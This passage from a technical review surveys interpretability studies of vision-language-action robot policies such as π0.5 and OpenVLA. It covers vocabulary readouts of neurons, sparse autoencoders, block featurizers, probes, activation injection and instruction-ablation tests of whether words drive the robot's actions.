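The optimistic case needs more than the natural latents theorem provides. The concept must be a natural latent over the data the system learns from. Researchers can check this without looking inside the network, by testing whether separate observations each reveal the concept and whether it explains what they have in common. The system's own latent must also mediate between those observations, which is harder to establish in a large network. Finally, the translation must be simple, which probes can test, and the system must use the concept when it acts, which patching can test. The theorem does not cover either of these last two conditions.

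The pessimistic case assumes that human concepts become harder to read as systems get better at prediction. Whether this happens in today's systems can be measured by comparing models of increasing strength. The pessimistic case also assumes that a readout which agrees with people everywhere they can check will fail where they can't. This can't be tested directly, but a partial test is to hide the truth from the people who label the training data while the experimenter knows it. For example, an experimenter could hide a weight in some boxes, have people label each box as heavy or light by sight, and see whether a readout trained on those labels follows the real weight or the labellers' guesses on new boxes. A readout that followed the guesses would be more informative than one that followed the real weight, because success with boxes may not carry over to a much stronger system.

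Both sides can agree that training on captions should make the concepts that captions name easier to find than contact, force and fine dynamics. Cai and colleagues counted how often concepts appear in the captions of LAION-400M, a large web dataset. A typical colour on their list appeared in 2.16% of captions and a typical object in 1.63%, compared with 0.0118% for terms about photo editing. Two versions of CLIP trained on those captions were better at recognising animals and objects than emotions, although emotions may be harder to see. None of their fifteen groups of concepts covers contact or force, but few people captioning a photo of a man holding a mug would mention how tightly he grips it.

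Contact and force may still be present in the latent, since a network may need them to predict video or robot actions well, but in a form that text did nothing to simplify. The prediction concerns the smallest probe that can find the concept, and the comparison has to rule out guesses based on appearance, for instance by using identical boxes with different weights inside. If a linear probe then reads grip force as easily as colour, video and action training must have made grip force readable without help from text.

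## Finding named concepts inside a vision-language-action model

If captions make concepts easy to find, a VLA is a good place to look, because its backbone was trained on captioned images before robot control. Researchers have searched several VLAs with tools based on different assumptions about how concepts are represented. The simplest assumption is that each concept belongs to a single neuron and has a word in the model's vocabulary. Sparse autoencoders require only that each concept have its own direction in the latent, and block-sparse featurizers allow it several dimensions.

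### Reading neurons through the vocabulary

A language model picks its next token by comparing its final latent with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied the same comparison to a VLA's weights. Each layer of the backbone contains a feed-forward network, whose output is a weighted sum:

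$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i.$$

When the latent $x$ enters the network, neuron $i$ adds a fixed value vector $w_i$ to it, scaled by the neuron's activity $f_i(x)$. The value vector has the same number of dimensions as the final latent, so the model's output layer can turn it into a score for every token. If the highest-scoring tokens are "tough", "strength" and "toughness", the neuron gets the label "strong". The method needs no extra training and no robot data, which is expensive.

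Häon and colleagues drew ten value vectors at random from each of the 18 layers of PaliGemma, and ten from each layer of a version of *π0* that outputs actions as tokens. They called a vector meaningful if at least four of its top 30 tokens followed a common pattern, and semantic if the pattern went beyond spelling. The two models had such vectors at similar rates, even though the *π0* version outputs only action tokens. The paper's introduction reports that under 25% of neurons were rewired for action prediction, but doesn't give the count behind that figure. Action tokens appeared among the top 100 tokens in every layer, most often in the last.

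A sample of 180 vectors per model could miss a loss of up to about ten percentage points. More fundamentally, a value vector is a weight. It may still correspond to the same words only because nothing in action training required it to change, and its neuron may never fire while the robot is working.

To test whether the words still mattered, Häon and colleagues grouped neurons by the words associated with them and held each chosen group's activity at a fixed value while the policy ran. In simulation they used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA that also outputs actions as tokens, on ten long tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation. Fixing the "fast" neurons moved the gripper 28% further on average than fixing the "slow" ones. Fixing "up" neurons in the second half of the network had about twelve times as much effect as fixing those in the first half.

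They then fine-tuned the *π0* variant to carry a toy penguin to a basket with a UR5 robot arm. The demonstrations included low, medium and high carries, all with the same instruction, so nothing in this data connected the word "low" to a height. Activating six "low" neurons nevertheless produced the lowest carries. Putting "low" in the instruction had a weaker effect, and activating six random neurons had hardly any. In a similar task, activating "slow" neurons gave the slowest predicted movements, although the arm executed only the unmodified policy's actions. Activating "high" and "fast" neurons made no clear difference. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy may already represent its normal movement as high and fast.

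Later tests of the method were less favourable. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, told a real robot running *π0.5* to "approach the chips" and activated neurons for red or yellow. Over ten attempts per condition, the results overlapped with those for random neurons, and naming the colour in the instruction worked better. The difference may arise because height and speed are properties of the movement itself, whereas approaching the red chips requires linking the word to a place in the image. The method also cannot be used on an action expert that outputs continuous movements, because such an expert has no vocabulary.

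### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from recorded activations, so it can find a concept that is spread over many neurons or that no word describes. It can do this only if the recordings include enough examples of the concept.

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained SAEs on *π0.5* and OpenVLA. They found some features for basic movements, some with recognisable meanings, and some that had memorised particular episodes. They trained a classifier on statistics of each feature's activity to separate general features from memorised ones. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reuses these statistics and lists them as the share of episodes in which the feature appears, how often it switches on, how long it stays on, and how strong it is. A person then named features by comparing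 their activity with video of the robot.

Most features were memorised. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that at most one in ten was general, and fewer than one in two hundred on OpenVLA. This is discouraging for ontology identification because a feature tied to one recorded scene is of little use for stating a goal in another. Swann and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on small datasets increases memorisation, while larger datasets favour general features.

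Ahmed and colleagues argue that the result depends on how the SAE was built. Swann and colleagues' main experiments averaged the activations of all tokens in a frame into one vector, which mixes the image patches showing a cup with hundreds of background patches. Other work also gives reason to distrust averaging. Grant and colleagues found that SAEs must process tokens separately to preserve the robot's actions. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) used SAE features to retrain policies that sometimes closed the gripper on air and then carried on as though they held the object. When the features were chosen from activations averaged over the whole image, the retrained policies still made this kind of error in 45.8% of attempts. Choosing the features from separate regions, such as the gripper and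 the target object, reduced this to 33.5%.

Ahmed and colleagues trained their own SAEs on each token separately, and replaced the human labeller with a fixed rule. Before examining any features, they listed concepts that the simulator could check on every frame, such as "the bowl is grasped" and "the gripper closes next". They named a feature after a concept if the concept was true at least 90% of the times the feature was on, and the feature was on at least 5% of the times the concept was true. The name then had to pass the same test on attempts they had not used to choose it.

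In each group of LIBERO tasks, between 15 and 31 of OpenVLA's sparse autoencoder (SAE) features for decisions and between 13 and 28 for states still matched the concepts they were named for when the objects started in new positions. No single neurons, raw coordinates, random directions or features from an untrained copy of OpenVLA did. Some SAE features also matched their named concepts on a task the SAE was not trained on. On *π0.5* in simulation, SAE features covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for raw coordinates.

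These numbers are compatible with the earlier count, since even 59 named features are under 0.4% of the 16,384 in the OpenVLA dictionary. But the two studies count different things, because the rule can't name a feature whose concept isn't on the list, however general the feature is. Ahmed and colleagues show that a few dozen dependable features exist and that a rule can find them.

### Concepts the dictionary misses

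A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have no feature for the concept someone wants. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* reports that this often happens in vision-language models, and that most SAE features in those models are hard to interpret, hard to steer with, or both. A probe can check whether the latent encodes a concept that the features miss, provided someone can label examples of it.

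Ahmed and colleagues ran this check on a real robot running *π0.5*, which had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. At the last token of the instruction, the names given to SAE features remained valid for 14 concepts. A linear probe detected every concept on the list from the backbone's activations, with a median AUROC of 0.998. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen frame where the concept is true ranks above one where it is false, so guessing would give 0.5.

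The same probe scored 0.87 on an untrained backbone, because the images and joint readings still pass through it. Most of a high score can therefore come from the input. In the action expert, the untrained copy scored 0.51, so the concepts there do depend on training. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to look for a world model in OpenVLA's hidden layers and found information about how the environment changes. The further such a result exceeds the score on an untrained copy, the better it supports the claim that the policy learned a world model.

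### Starting from what the robot does

Jin and colleagues reduced the gripper's path in each attempt to the few points needed to approximate it with straight lines, since those points tend to fall where something happens, such as a grasp. They grouped similar moments from different attempts at the same task and ranked SAE features by how sharply their activity changed at those moments. For OpenVLA, a vision-language model then described each group in a short phrase, which did not affect the ranking. The approach doesn't need a list of concepts to start from, but it misses events that leave the gripper's path unchanged, such as an object slipping.

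To test the ranking, they switched features off one at a time. On OpenVLA, switching off one of the five top-ranked features cut the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while switching off a random feature did not lower it. In the backbone of *π0.5*, no ranking identified features whose removal lowered success by more than 3 percentage points on average. In its action expert, switching off almost any highly ranked feature brought success close to zero under every ranking, so a feature there can have a large effect without representing anything as specific as a grasp.

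The features may not be special directions either. In a separate comparison, Jin and colleagues weakened a chosen feature in the action expert, and the success rate fell from 99% to 77%. An equally large change along a direction found by principal component analysis, a much simpler method, lowered it to 79.5%.

Good reconstruction also doesn't reliably show that an SAE has captured what the policy uses. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues' SAE explained 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but the robot failed every task when they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions. They explain that OpenVLA rounds each part of an action to one of 256 values, so a small error can select the wrong value and then compound over many steps. With the same kind of replacement, *π0.5*, which outputs continuous movements, still succeeded over 95% of the time.

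The features also vary with the SAE's random starting point. At most two of the five top-ranked features matched between pairs of SAEs trained from different starts. Ahmed and colleagues found much better agreement on OpenVLA, where two SAEs shared 81–83% of their named features. Features that pass a test on new attempts may well be the most likely to reappear. Even so, a safety check should record a feature's concept and the test it passed, because the feature's number in the dictionary will change between SAEs.

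### When one direction is not enough

All of these SAEs assume that each feature is a single direction. Suppose instead that a policy encodes how far a drawer is open with latents that trace a helix, a curve shaped like a spring, as the drawer opens. One number specifies a position on the helix, but the curve spans three dimensions, and an SAE feature can only add a vector of varying length in one fixed direction. To reconstruct the whole curve using a few features at a time, the SAE learns many features that each cover a short arc. A person inspecting them might find one for "open about 5 cm" and another for "open about 8 cm", but none for "how far the drawer is open".

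*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies block-sparse featurizers to this problem. A block-sparse featurizer rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{x} = \sum_g z_g D_g, \quad \text{with most } z_g = 0,$$

where $z_g$ is a short list of numbers instead of one number, and $D_g$ is a matrix with one direction for each number in the list. With lists of three, a single block can hold the whole helix. The length of $z_g$ shows how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block shows where on the curve the activation lies. With lists of one, the method reduces to an ordinary SAE.

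The three numbers have no individual meaning, because rotating them and applying the opposite rotation in $D_g$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged. LeJEPA likewise leaves the rotation of its whole latent undetermined. A person still has to work out which direction along the curve means "more open", but only has to search three dimensions.

The researchers trained block featurizers and ordinary SAEs on the same data, about 52 million activations from 45,344 robot episodes, keeping every image, text and state token separate. This was roughly a hundred times as many as Swann and colleagues used. For the steering test, the researchers placed two objects at opposite ends of a table and told MolmoAct2, a VLA, to pick up one of them. They then looked for a small set of features they could edit to send the arm to the other object.

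They made the edits in three places: at the noun in the instruction, at the 63 image tokens that cover the table, and at the token from which the model reads out its action. The reference was full activation patching at the same layer, so a recovery of 100% means that the edited features moved the predicted endpoint as far as patching did, in the same direction. The table gives the average number of features and average recovery over 52 held-out comparisons. The last column is for a variant that prioritizes reconstructing whatever affects the predicted action.

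| Edited tokens | Ordinary SAE | Block featurizer | Action-weighted block featurizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, layer 3 | 3.50 features, 81.9% | 2.15 blocks, 83.8% | 2.56 blocks, 78.9% (found for 50 of 52) |
| Image, layer 7 | 36.25 features, 97.3% | 20.40 blocks, 84.6% | 16.33 blocks, 88.3% |
| Action readout, layer 23 | 1.00 feature, 98.2% | 1.00 block, 99.7% | 1.08 blocks, 83.9% |

The ordinary SAE clearly did best on the image tokens, and it also beat the action-weighted variant in the other two rows. The feature counts make the blocks look more compact than they are, because twenty blocks of three contain about 61 numbers, against 36 for the SAE. The blocks reduce the number of features that a person must understand and label, but not the amount of the latent that has to change.

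The blocks had a clearer advantage when the robot carried out the whole task. With fixed edits at the noun, the robot chose the substituted object in all 60 attempts and put it in the basket in 56. With SAE features, it chose the substituted object 53 times and put it in the basket 45 times.

### Words, positions and movements

Object names were easy to find in these models. Altering two to four features at the noun was enough to change which object the arm reached for. In *π0.5*, one block responded both to words for containers and to image patches that showed them, and different parts of the block responded to different containers. Training on captioned images should produce this kind of shared representation.

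An object's position in the image required many more features, because the information is spread over dozens of tokens. By layer 23, a single feature was enough to change where the arm reached. However, the test used only two places, at opposite ends of the table, so a single left-to-right direction could distinguish them. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether one feature can represent any position. One block in *π0.5* tracked the gripper's position in all three dimensions during an episode. The policy receives joint angles, not the gripper's position, so it must have computed the position from those angles or inferred it from the images.

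An SAE is barely needed to find upcoming movements in an action expert. In LingBot-VLA, another VLA with an action expert, Ahmed and colleagues could identify up to 25 decisions in a pot-lifting task from raw coordinates, close to the 28 or 29 they identified with an SAE. The SAE helped more with the state of the robot and the objects it handles, where they identified 9 or 10 concepts with it and only 4 from raw coordinates. Some of the success with movements is trivial, because on the real robot 57–59% of the variance in the action expert's final activations was a copy of the action it was about to output.

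How easily a concept can be found depends on the robot training as well as on text. Captions almost never mention a gripper's next movement, but that movement is easy to read wherever it was a target of the robot training. The studies used untrained networks as controls, so their results can't separate the effect of text from that of other training. A VLA trained on the same robot data without a text-trained backbone would be a better control. The studies also did not test grip force. The concept list of Ahmed and colleagues includes whether an object is touched, but not how hard the gripper holds it.

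### What a label adds

Labeling a feature turns its numerical value into a claim that someone can act on, for example by stopping the robot if "bowl grasped" is off while the arm is lifting. To test how useful such labels are, Ahmed and colleagues trained two failure detectors, one on the named features and one on the full activations. On *π0.5* in simulation, the two detectors performed almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.991 and 0.988 respectively, but the one trained on named features raised half as many false alarms.

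The detector also uses the feature names to explain its alarms. If "the gripper closes next" is on while "the gripper is near the bowl" is off, it reports that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. These explanations were much less reliable than the alarms. On OpenVLA they gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to stages of the task that their concept list doesn't cover. The 5% threshold may also contribute. A feature can be named "near the bowl" even if it is off in 95% of the frames where the gripper is near the bowl, so its being off is weak evidence that the policy doesn't represent the gripper as near the bowl.

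A feature labelled as a fact about the world can also track what the policy represents as true, even when it is false. On the real robot, features named for holding the lid fired briefly in attempts where the robot never grasped it. Lee and colleagues found features that became strongly active when a policy carried on as if it held an object it had missed. Such features are useful for explaining the robot's behaviour, but they would mislead someone who needs to know whether the lid is in the gripper.

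A label may also be too narrow. A feature that seems to represent "releasing the bowl onto the plate" may contribute to releasing objects in general. Jin and colleagues weakened the features that responded most to particular events in one task, both in that task and in a different one. In the action expert of *π0.5*, success fell by 24.0 points in the original task and 26.9 in the other.

Words chosen from a vocabulary can also be ambiguous. Half of the "slow" neurons that Häon and colleagues used on the UR5 were neurons for "safe", and two of the six "low" neurons had both "low" and "high" among their top tokens. The researchers warn that a group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

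One way to test a label is to retrain the model without the data the label describes. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* describes a block in *π0.5* that seemed to mark recovery from a failed grasp. It was active in 56 of 81 moments of recovery and in none of 25 successful grasps. The researchers retrained the policy without learning from the moments when this block was active, about 1.4% of the training tokens. When they forced the gripper shut before a grasp, the new policy took at least four times as long to reopen it, yet it still completed every ordinary trial. This is better evidence for the label "recovery" than a set of matching video clips, because the label correctly predicted which skill the retraining would impair.

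A label can pass every test of prediction and still mislead someone who uses it to control the robot. On OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues held one named feature at a high value, and the arm moved in the named direction for 12 of 14 movements. On *π0.5*, the same procedure moved the arm the opposite way. The feature for movement along the positive x-axis was active almost only when the policy was about to move that way, but forcing it on reduced such movements from 36% of steps to 6%. Probes trained directly on the labels also pointed the wrong way, so the SAE was not the cause.

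## Testing whether words and concepts drive the robot's actions

A probe can recover a concept from a policy's latents even if the policy doesn't use that concept to act. Suppose one layer's latent has two coordinates, $h = (w, p)$. The coordinate $w$ is 1 if the instruction names the red cup and −1 if it names the blue one, and $p$ is the position of the cup that the arm usually picks up in this scene. If the next layer computes the arm's target as $0 \cdot w + 1 \cdot p$, the arm goes to the usual cup regardless of the instruction, yet a probe recovers the named colour perfectly. Training on demonstrations can easily produce such a policy if each scene is always paired with the same task.

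The probe can't detect that zero, because it reads the latent and not what later layers do with it. Experimenters can detect it by changing $w$ from 1 to −1, leaving $p$ alone and watching the arm. They intervene either from outside, by changing the instruction or the scene, or from inside, by overwriting activations. Editing a few blocks at the noun was enough to redirect MolmoAct2's arm, so the weight is clearly not always zero. It is harder to determine when the words matter and how much.

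### Injecting one task into another

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran the largest set of such interventions, with over 420,000 episodes across five VLAs and one policy without language. In their main experiment, they saved a policy's activations at every step of a successful attempt at task A. They then put the robot in the scene for task B and overwrote the policy's activations at each step with the saved ones. For *π0.5*, they overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 positions that produce upcoming actions.

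To score the result, they compare the injected robot's action at step $t$ with the actions from ordinary runs of A and B:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{A}) - \cos(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{B}).$$

A positive $\Delta_t$ means the action points more toward A than toward B. The main override rate leaves out near-ties, where $\Delta_t$ is within 0.05 of zero. For instance, cosines of 0.80 with A and 0.78 with B count for neither side. A second rate includes near-ties and counts any value above zero as an override.

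| Model | Success at task B under injection | Override, ties left out | Override, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| *π0.5* | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.8% (gripper velocity) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% (gripper velocity) |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

*π0.5* followed the injected task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes under either rule for ties. For X-VLA, the conclusion depends on how ties are treated. With ties included, its rate is 52.8% when computed from the gripper's velocity and 39.5% when computed from the action itself. The two GR00T figures are also based on different measures of movement, so ties don't explain the whole gap between them.

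Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies replay a "coordinate-bound motor program", a movement tied to fixed positions in the workspace. For *π0.5*, though, the place where they intervened nearly guarantees the result. Almost no computation remains after the expert's last layer, so the saved activations fix the direction in which the expert moves from noise to actions. In run A, those directions led from the noise $\epsilon_A$ to the action $a_A$, a total change of $a_A - \epsilon_A$. Applied to run B, which starts from different noise $\epsilon_B$, they give

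$$\epsilon_B + (a_A - \epsilon_A) = a_A + (\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A).$$

Grant and colleagues give this formula and report that reusing A's noise reproduced A's action exactly. The robot is therefore replaying a recorded movement that the scene in front of it cannot alter, and it would do the same even if its policy had an excellent concept of a cup.

The lower rate for SmolVLA may partly reflect a weaker intervention. Because of how its code is structured, the researchers could overwrite only the feed-forward network's contribution to each layer, leaving the rest of the latent in place. They attribute the lower rate to how SmolVLA interleaves its backbone and expert, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

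They also injected random vectors of the same size into *π0.5*. Its actions were closer to task A's about half the time, as expected by chance, and the robot often failed at both tasks. A large disturbance alone therefore does not push the policy into task A.

The physical test used *π0.5* on a UR10e arm with two tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. Injection made the arm carry out the block task in all 26 attempts and the toy task in 18 of 26. The researchers then moved the object 10–15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 runs, the injected arm closed its gripper at the old position and opened it at the recorded release point. It picked up the wrong block if one was at the old position, and otherwise gripped nothing.

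Without injection, the same policy reached for the moved object. So the policy as a whole could locate the object, while the activations in its last layers encoded a movement. This matters when choosing which layers to examine for ontology identification, because a goal attached to those last layers would be about a trajectory.

Moving objects gives better evidence that policies depend on memorised positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) is a variant of the LIBERO benchmark built to expose memorisation. Grant and colleagues report that *π0.5*'s success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38% when objects started in new positions. This test doesn't overwrite activations, but it also doesn't show whether the policy failed to find the object or failed to adapt its grasp.

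### Removing the instruction

A simpler intervention is to give the robot an empty instruction. Grant and colleagues did this, as did Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) in *When Vision Overrides Language*. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks. In the Goal suite, all the tasks share one scene. The other suites vary the objects, their arrangement or both, so the scene often reveals the task. The table gives success rates with the instruction and then without it.

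| LIBERO suite | *π0.5*, Grant and colleagues | *π0.5*, Fang and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 92.6% → 5.8% | 98.0% → 10.2% | 97.9% → 10.0% |
| Object | 91.0% → 31.6% | 98.2% → 56.6% | 98.4% → 98.2% |
| Spatial | 91.0% → 55.0% | 98.8% → 68.2% | 97.6% → 83.2% |
| Long | 86.4% → 56.6% | 92.4% → 71.6% | 94.5% → 85.0% |

On the Goal suite, these policies succeeded about 10% of the time, which is what a robot would achieve by always attempting the same one of the ten tasks. Results on the Object suite varied widely by model. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate barely fell, SmolVLA's fell from 89.2% to zero, and GR00T N1.5 kept 70%.

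Grant and colleagues also instructed *π0.5* not to do the task, and it did the task in 96.7% of 30 attempts. A linear probe on the late layers of each VLA could distinguish the kinds of prompt with over 99% accuracy, so information can be decodable from a model without being used to choose its actions. But the probe result is weaker than it looks, because distinguishing an empty prompt from a sentence, or a command from its negation, is much easier than identifying which object the sentence names.

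In another test they changed the object's name and compared where *π0.5*'s gripper ended up. The name made no significant difference in any of three suites. They infer that the policy needs an object name to start moving, but that the name doesn't affect where it goes. That can't be true in general, because *π0.5* completes over 90% of the Goal tasks, and only the instruction distinguishes those tasks from each other. Perhaps the rest of each instruction was enough to identify the familiar task.

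### When the words and the scene disagree

An empty instruction gives the robot nothing to follow. Fang and colleagues made a harder test, LIBERO-CF, which keeps the familiar scenes but asks for a different task that the robot could physically do there. They recorded whether the gripper touched the newly named object, and whether it touched the object from the task the robot had practised in that scene.

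*π0.5* touched the named object in 30.8% of attempts and the practised one in 65.6%. It completed the requested task in 13.2% of attempts and the practised task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT did worse, completing the requested task in 0.4% of attempts and the practised one in 78.6%. Because the robots often completed the practised task instead of the requested one, poor motor skill alone doesn't explain these failures.

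Removing the practised object from the scene, while keeping the instructions the same, raised the rate of touching the named object from 39.0% to 64.4% and doubled task success from 20% to 40%, averaged over three models. The policies could often connect the word to the object, but seeing the practised object influenced their actions more than the word did.

Fang and colleagues then amplified whatever effect the words had. Let $a_\ell$ be the action that the policy predicts with the instruction and $a_0$ the action predicted without one. The robot executes

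$$a = a_0 + \omega\,(a_\ell - a_0).$$

With $\omega = 1$ this is the ordinary policy, and a larger $\omega$ amplifies the instruction's effect on the action. With $\omega = 1.5$ and a separately trained vision-only policy supplying $a_0$, *π0.5* touched the named object in 46.3% of attempts instead of 30.8%. The instruction had been shifting the action in roughly the right direction, but too weakly. OpenVLA-OFT rose only from 4.7% to 11.3%, even with $\omega = 3$, because multiplying a difference close to zero has little effect.

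Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, tried smaller edits. Changing "moka pot" to "frypan" reduced *π0.5*'s success rate from 75% to 30%, while changing "white mug" to "red mug" in another task raised it from 75% to 100%. They take continued success as a sign that the policy is still doing the original task. The drop for "frypan" shows that the word mattered, but the experimenter has to record which object the arm approached to know whether it went to the frypan.

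### Tracing the instruction through the network

Grant and colleagues ran a more informative injection early in the network. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then edited the backbone's latents at the instruction's positions. The edit used a single direction, calculated from the average difference between runs with the real instruction and runs with the filler. They tested *π0.5* on the Goal suite, where the robot can't infer the task from the scene.

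Given only filler, *π0.5* completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 attempts. Adding the direction at one early layer raised this to 113, compared with 139 with the real instruction. Adding a random direction of the same size gave 6 successes, and adding a direction from another task gave 2. Similar edits worked on X-VLA, GR00T N1.5 and SmolVLA, though SmolVLA needed a separate edit at each word position. They largely failed on OpenVLA-OFT.

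This is strong causal evidence that the backbone's encoding of the instruction selects the goal. Unlike the injection into the expert's last layers, this edit leaves the rest of the network to process the scene and compute the movement. The evidence is limited, however, because the edit restored tasks the policy already knew and was never tested against a different instruction.

Shi and colleagues located the route by blocking attention, which lets one token's latent receive information from another's. They blocked it either between text and images while the backbone encoded the scene, or from the action positions to the text or images while the expert generated actions. The table gives *π0.5*'s success rates.

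| Blocked attention | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Actions to text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Actions to images | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Between text and images | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| Between text and images, and actions to text | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |

Blocking the exchange between text and images cut success on the Goal suite to 11.5%, so the instruction must reach the actions mainly through the image tokens, which absorb it while the backbone encodes the scene. The expert therefore depends on language more than one would infer from the "actions to text" row alone. When both routes are blocked (last row), most scores are close to those that Fang and colleagues obtained with no instruction.

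The Long column shows that blocking can mislead. Cutting the exchange between text and images reduced success to zero, but cutting a second connection as well brought it back to 71.5%. The text latents, formed without any view of the scene, were probably disrupting the expert. Missing information can't explain the zero, because the second cut removed even more.

The 39.0% in the same column has a similar problem, because most of the drop came from blocking two tokens that carry no information about the task. When Shi and colleagues blocked only the words of the instruction, success stayed at 86.0%. When they blocked only the start marker and the line break, it fell to 57.5%.

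OpenVLA failed every task when its action tokens couldn't attend to the prompt. Blocking the prompt also blocked the fixed question that surrounds every instruction, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction's meaning. Shi and colleagues say these tests show only what a policy needs under a particular intervention.

### When a good reconstruction breaks the policy

Like Jin and colleagues, Grant and colleagues ran robots on a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) output instead of the original activations. An SAE trained on the average of *π0.5*'s 50 action tokens explained over 95% of the variance, but using its output reduced the success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%. With an SAE that processed each token separately, the success rate was 81.3%.

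Averaging gives the first and fiftieth upcoming actions the same latent, so it erases the difference between approaching an object and letting go of it.

The drop in success rate depends on the model. Under the same full replacement, averaged SAEs cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 7.3%, but GR00T N1.5 and SmolVLA stayed within two points of their normal rates. X-VLA did better with averaged SAEs (80.4%) than with SAEs that processed each token separately (50.6%).

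Success also depends on how the researchers put the SAE's output back. In single settings where full replacement had failed almost completely, adding only the SAE's edit to the original activations raised the success rate to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT, 82.0% on GR00T N1.5 and 100% on X-VLA. They didn't test this method on π0.5.

### Small changes to the sentence

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for subtler effects than success or failure. They took 10,000 moments from demonstrations in LIBERO's Long suite and altered the instructions in five ways. They replaced a word with a synonym, replaced it with a more general term ("apple" with "fruit"), reversed a direction, named an object that was not in the scene, or deleted the instruction. They measured how each change affected the action experts of *π0.5* and GR00T N1.7.

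Both models responded weakly to synonyms and general terms, as they should. More worryingly, they also responded weakly to instructions that named absent objects. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. Deleting the instruction had a strong effect, and reversing a direction had an especially strong one.

Their exact method was activation patching. They ran the policy on the altered instruction, restored one layer's activations from the original instruction, and measured the change in the flow-matching error $M$. This is slow because every layer needs its own run. They therefore screened the layers with attribution patching, which estimates the same change from a gradient:

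$$(a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{altered}}) \cdot \nabla M(a_{\text{altered}}).$$

The estimates closely tracked the exact results for GR00T N1.7, with a correlation of 0.946, but for *π0.5* the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the worst cases, the estimates had the wrong sign. In four layers the estimate was between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact change was between −0.05 and −0.35. Restoring the activations in these layers brought the predicted action closer to the demonstration, but the estimates showed almost no change.

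A gradient estimates only the effect of small changes to an activation. Suppose the arm's target switches from the left plate to the right one once an activation crosses a threshold. On either side of the threshold, a small change does nothing and the gradient is close to zero, but replacing the whole activation crosses the threshold and changes the target. A choice between two objects could easily work this way, so anyone using attribution patching on a new VLA should check a sample of layers by exact patching.

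Wulff and Cangelosi also did not run the predicted actions on a robot. They compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so a strong effect shows that the word "right" changed the predicted action, but it doesn't show that the arm would have moved to the right-hand plate. They suggest that their findings are consistent with those of Grant and colleagues, because an instruction can change the computation without changing whether the task succeeds.

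### Do the benchmarks make the instruction redundant?

Most of these results may reflect the benchmark's design. If a scene has only one practised task, a policy can succeed while ignoring the instruction, so a test in that scene can't show whether the policy could have followed it. *RoboSemanticBench* (2026) adds that LIBERO and similar benchmarks build their instructions from short templates, which cover a narrow range of meanings. Results across LIBERO's suites support this explanation, since policies depend heavily on the instruction in the one suite where they need it.

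In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built scenes with several objects that the robot could pick up, only one of which matched the instruction. They fine-tuned four policies on 100 demonstrations per task and tested them in new scenes. In the category test, with one target among six objects, *π0.5* reached the named object 74% of the time. When they named a different object in the same scenes, it reached that object 72% of the time. A random choice would succeed about 17% of the time, so the policy was clearly using the word to choose its target.

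The same policy also grasped objects when it had no valid target. With an empty instruction, it reached an object in every scene and lifted one in 64% of them. When the instruction named an absent object, it reached an object in 99% of scenes and lifted one in 66%. The redundancy argument applies here too, because every demonstration involved picking something up. The policy therefore learned to use the instruction to choose an object, but not to decide whether to act.

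The four policies did poorly on spatial words. In that test, two objects of the same kind stood in different positions relative to a third, and the instruction identified one by its position, such as the one to the left of the third object. The policies reached the correct object between 36% and 51% of the time, no better than choosing between the two at random. Together with the strong response that Wulff and Cangelosi measured, this suggests that a direction word can change the action a great deal without sending the arm to the right place.

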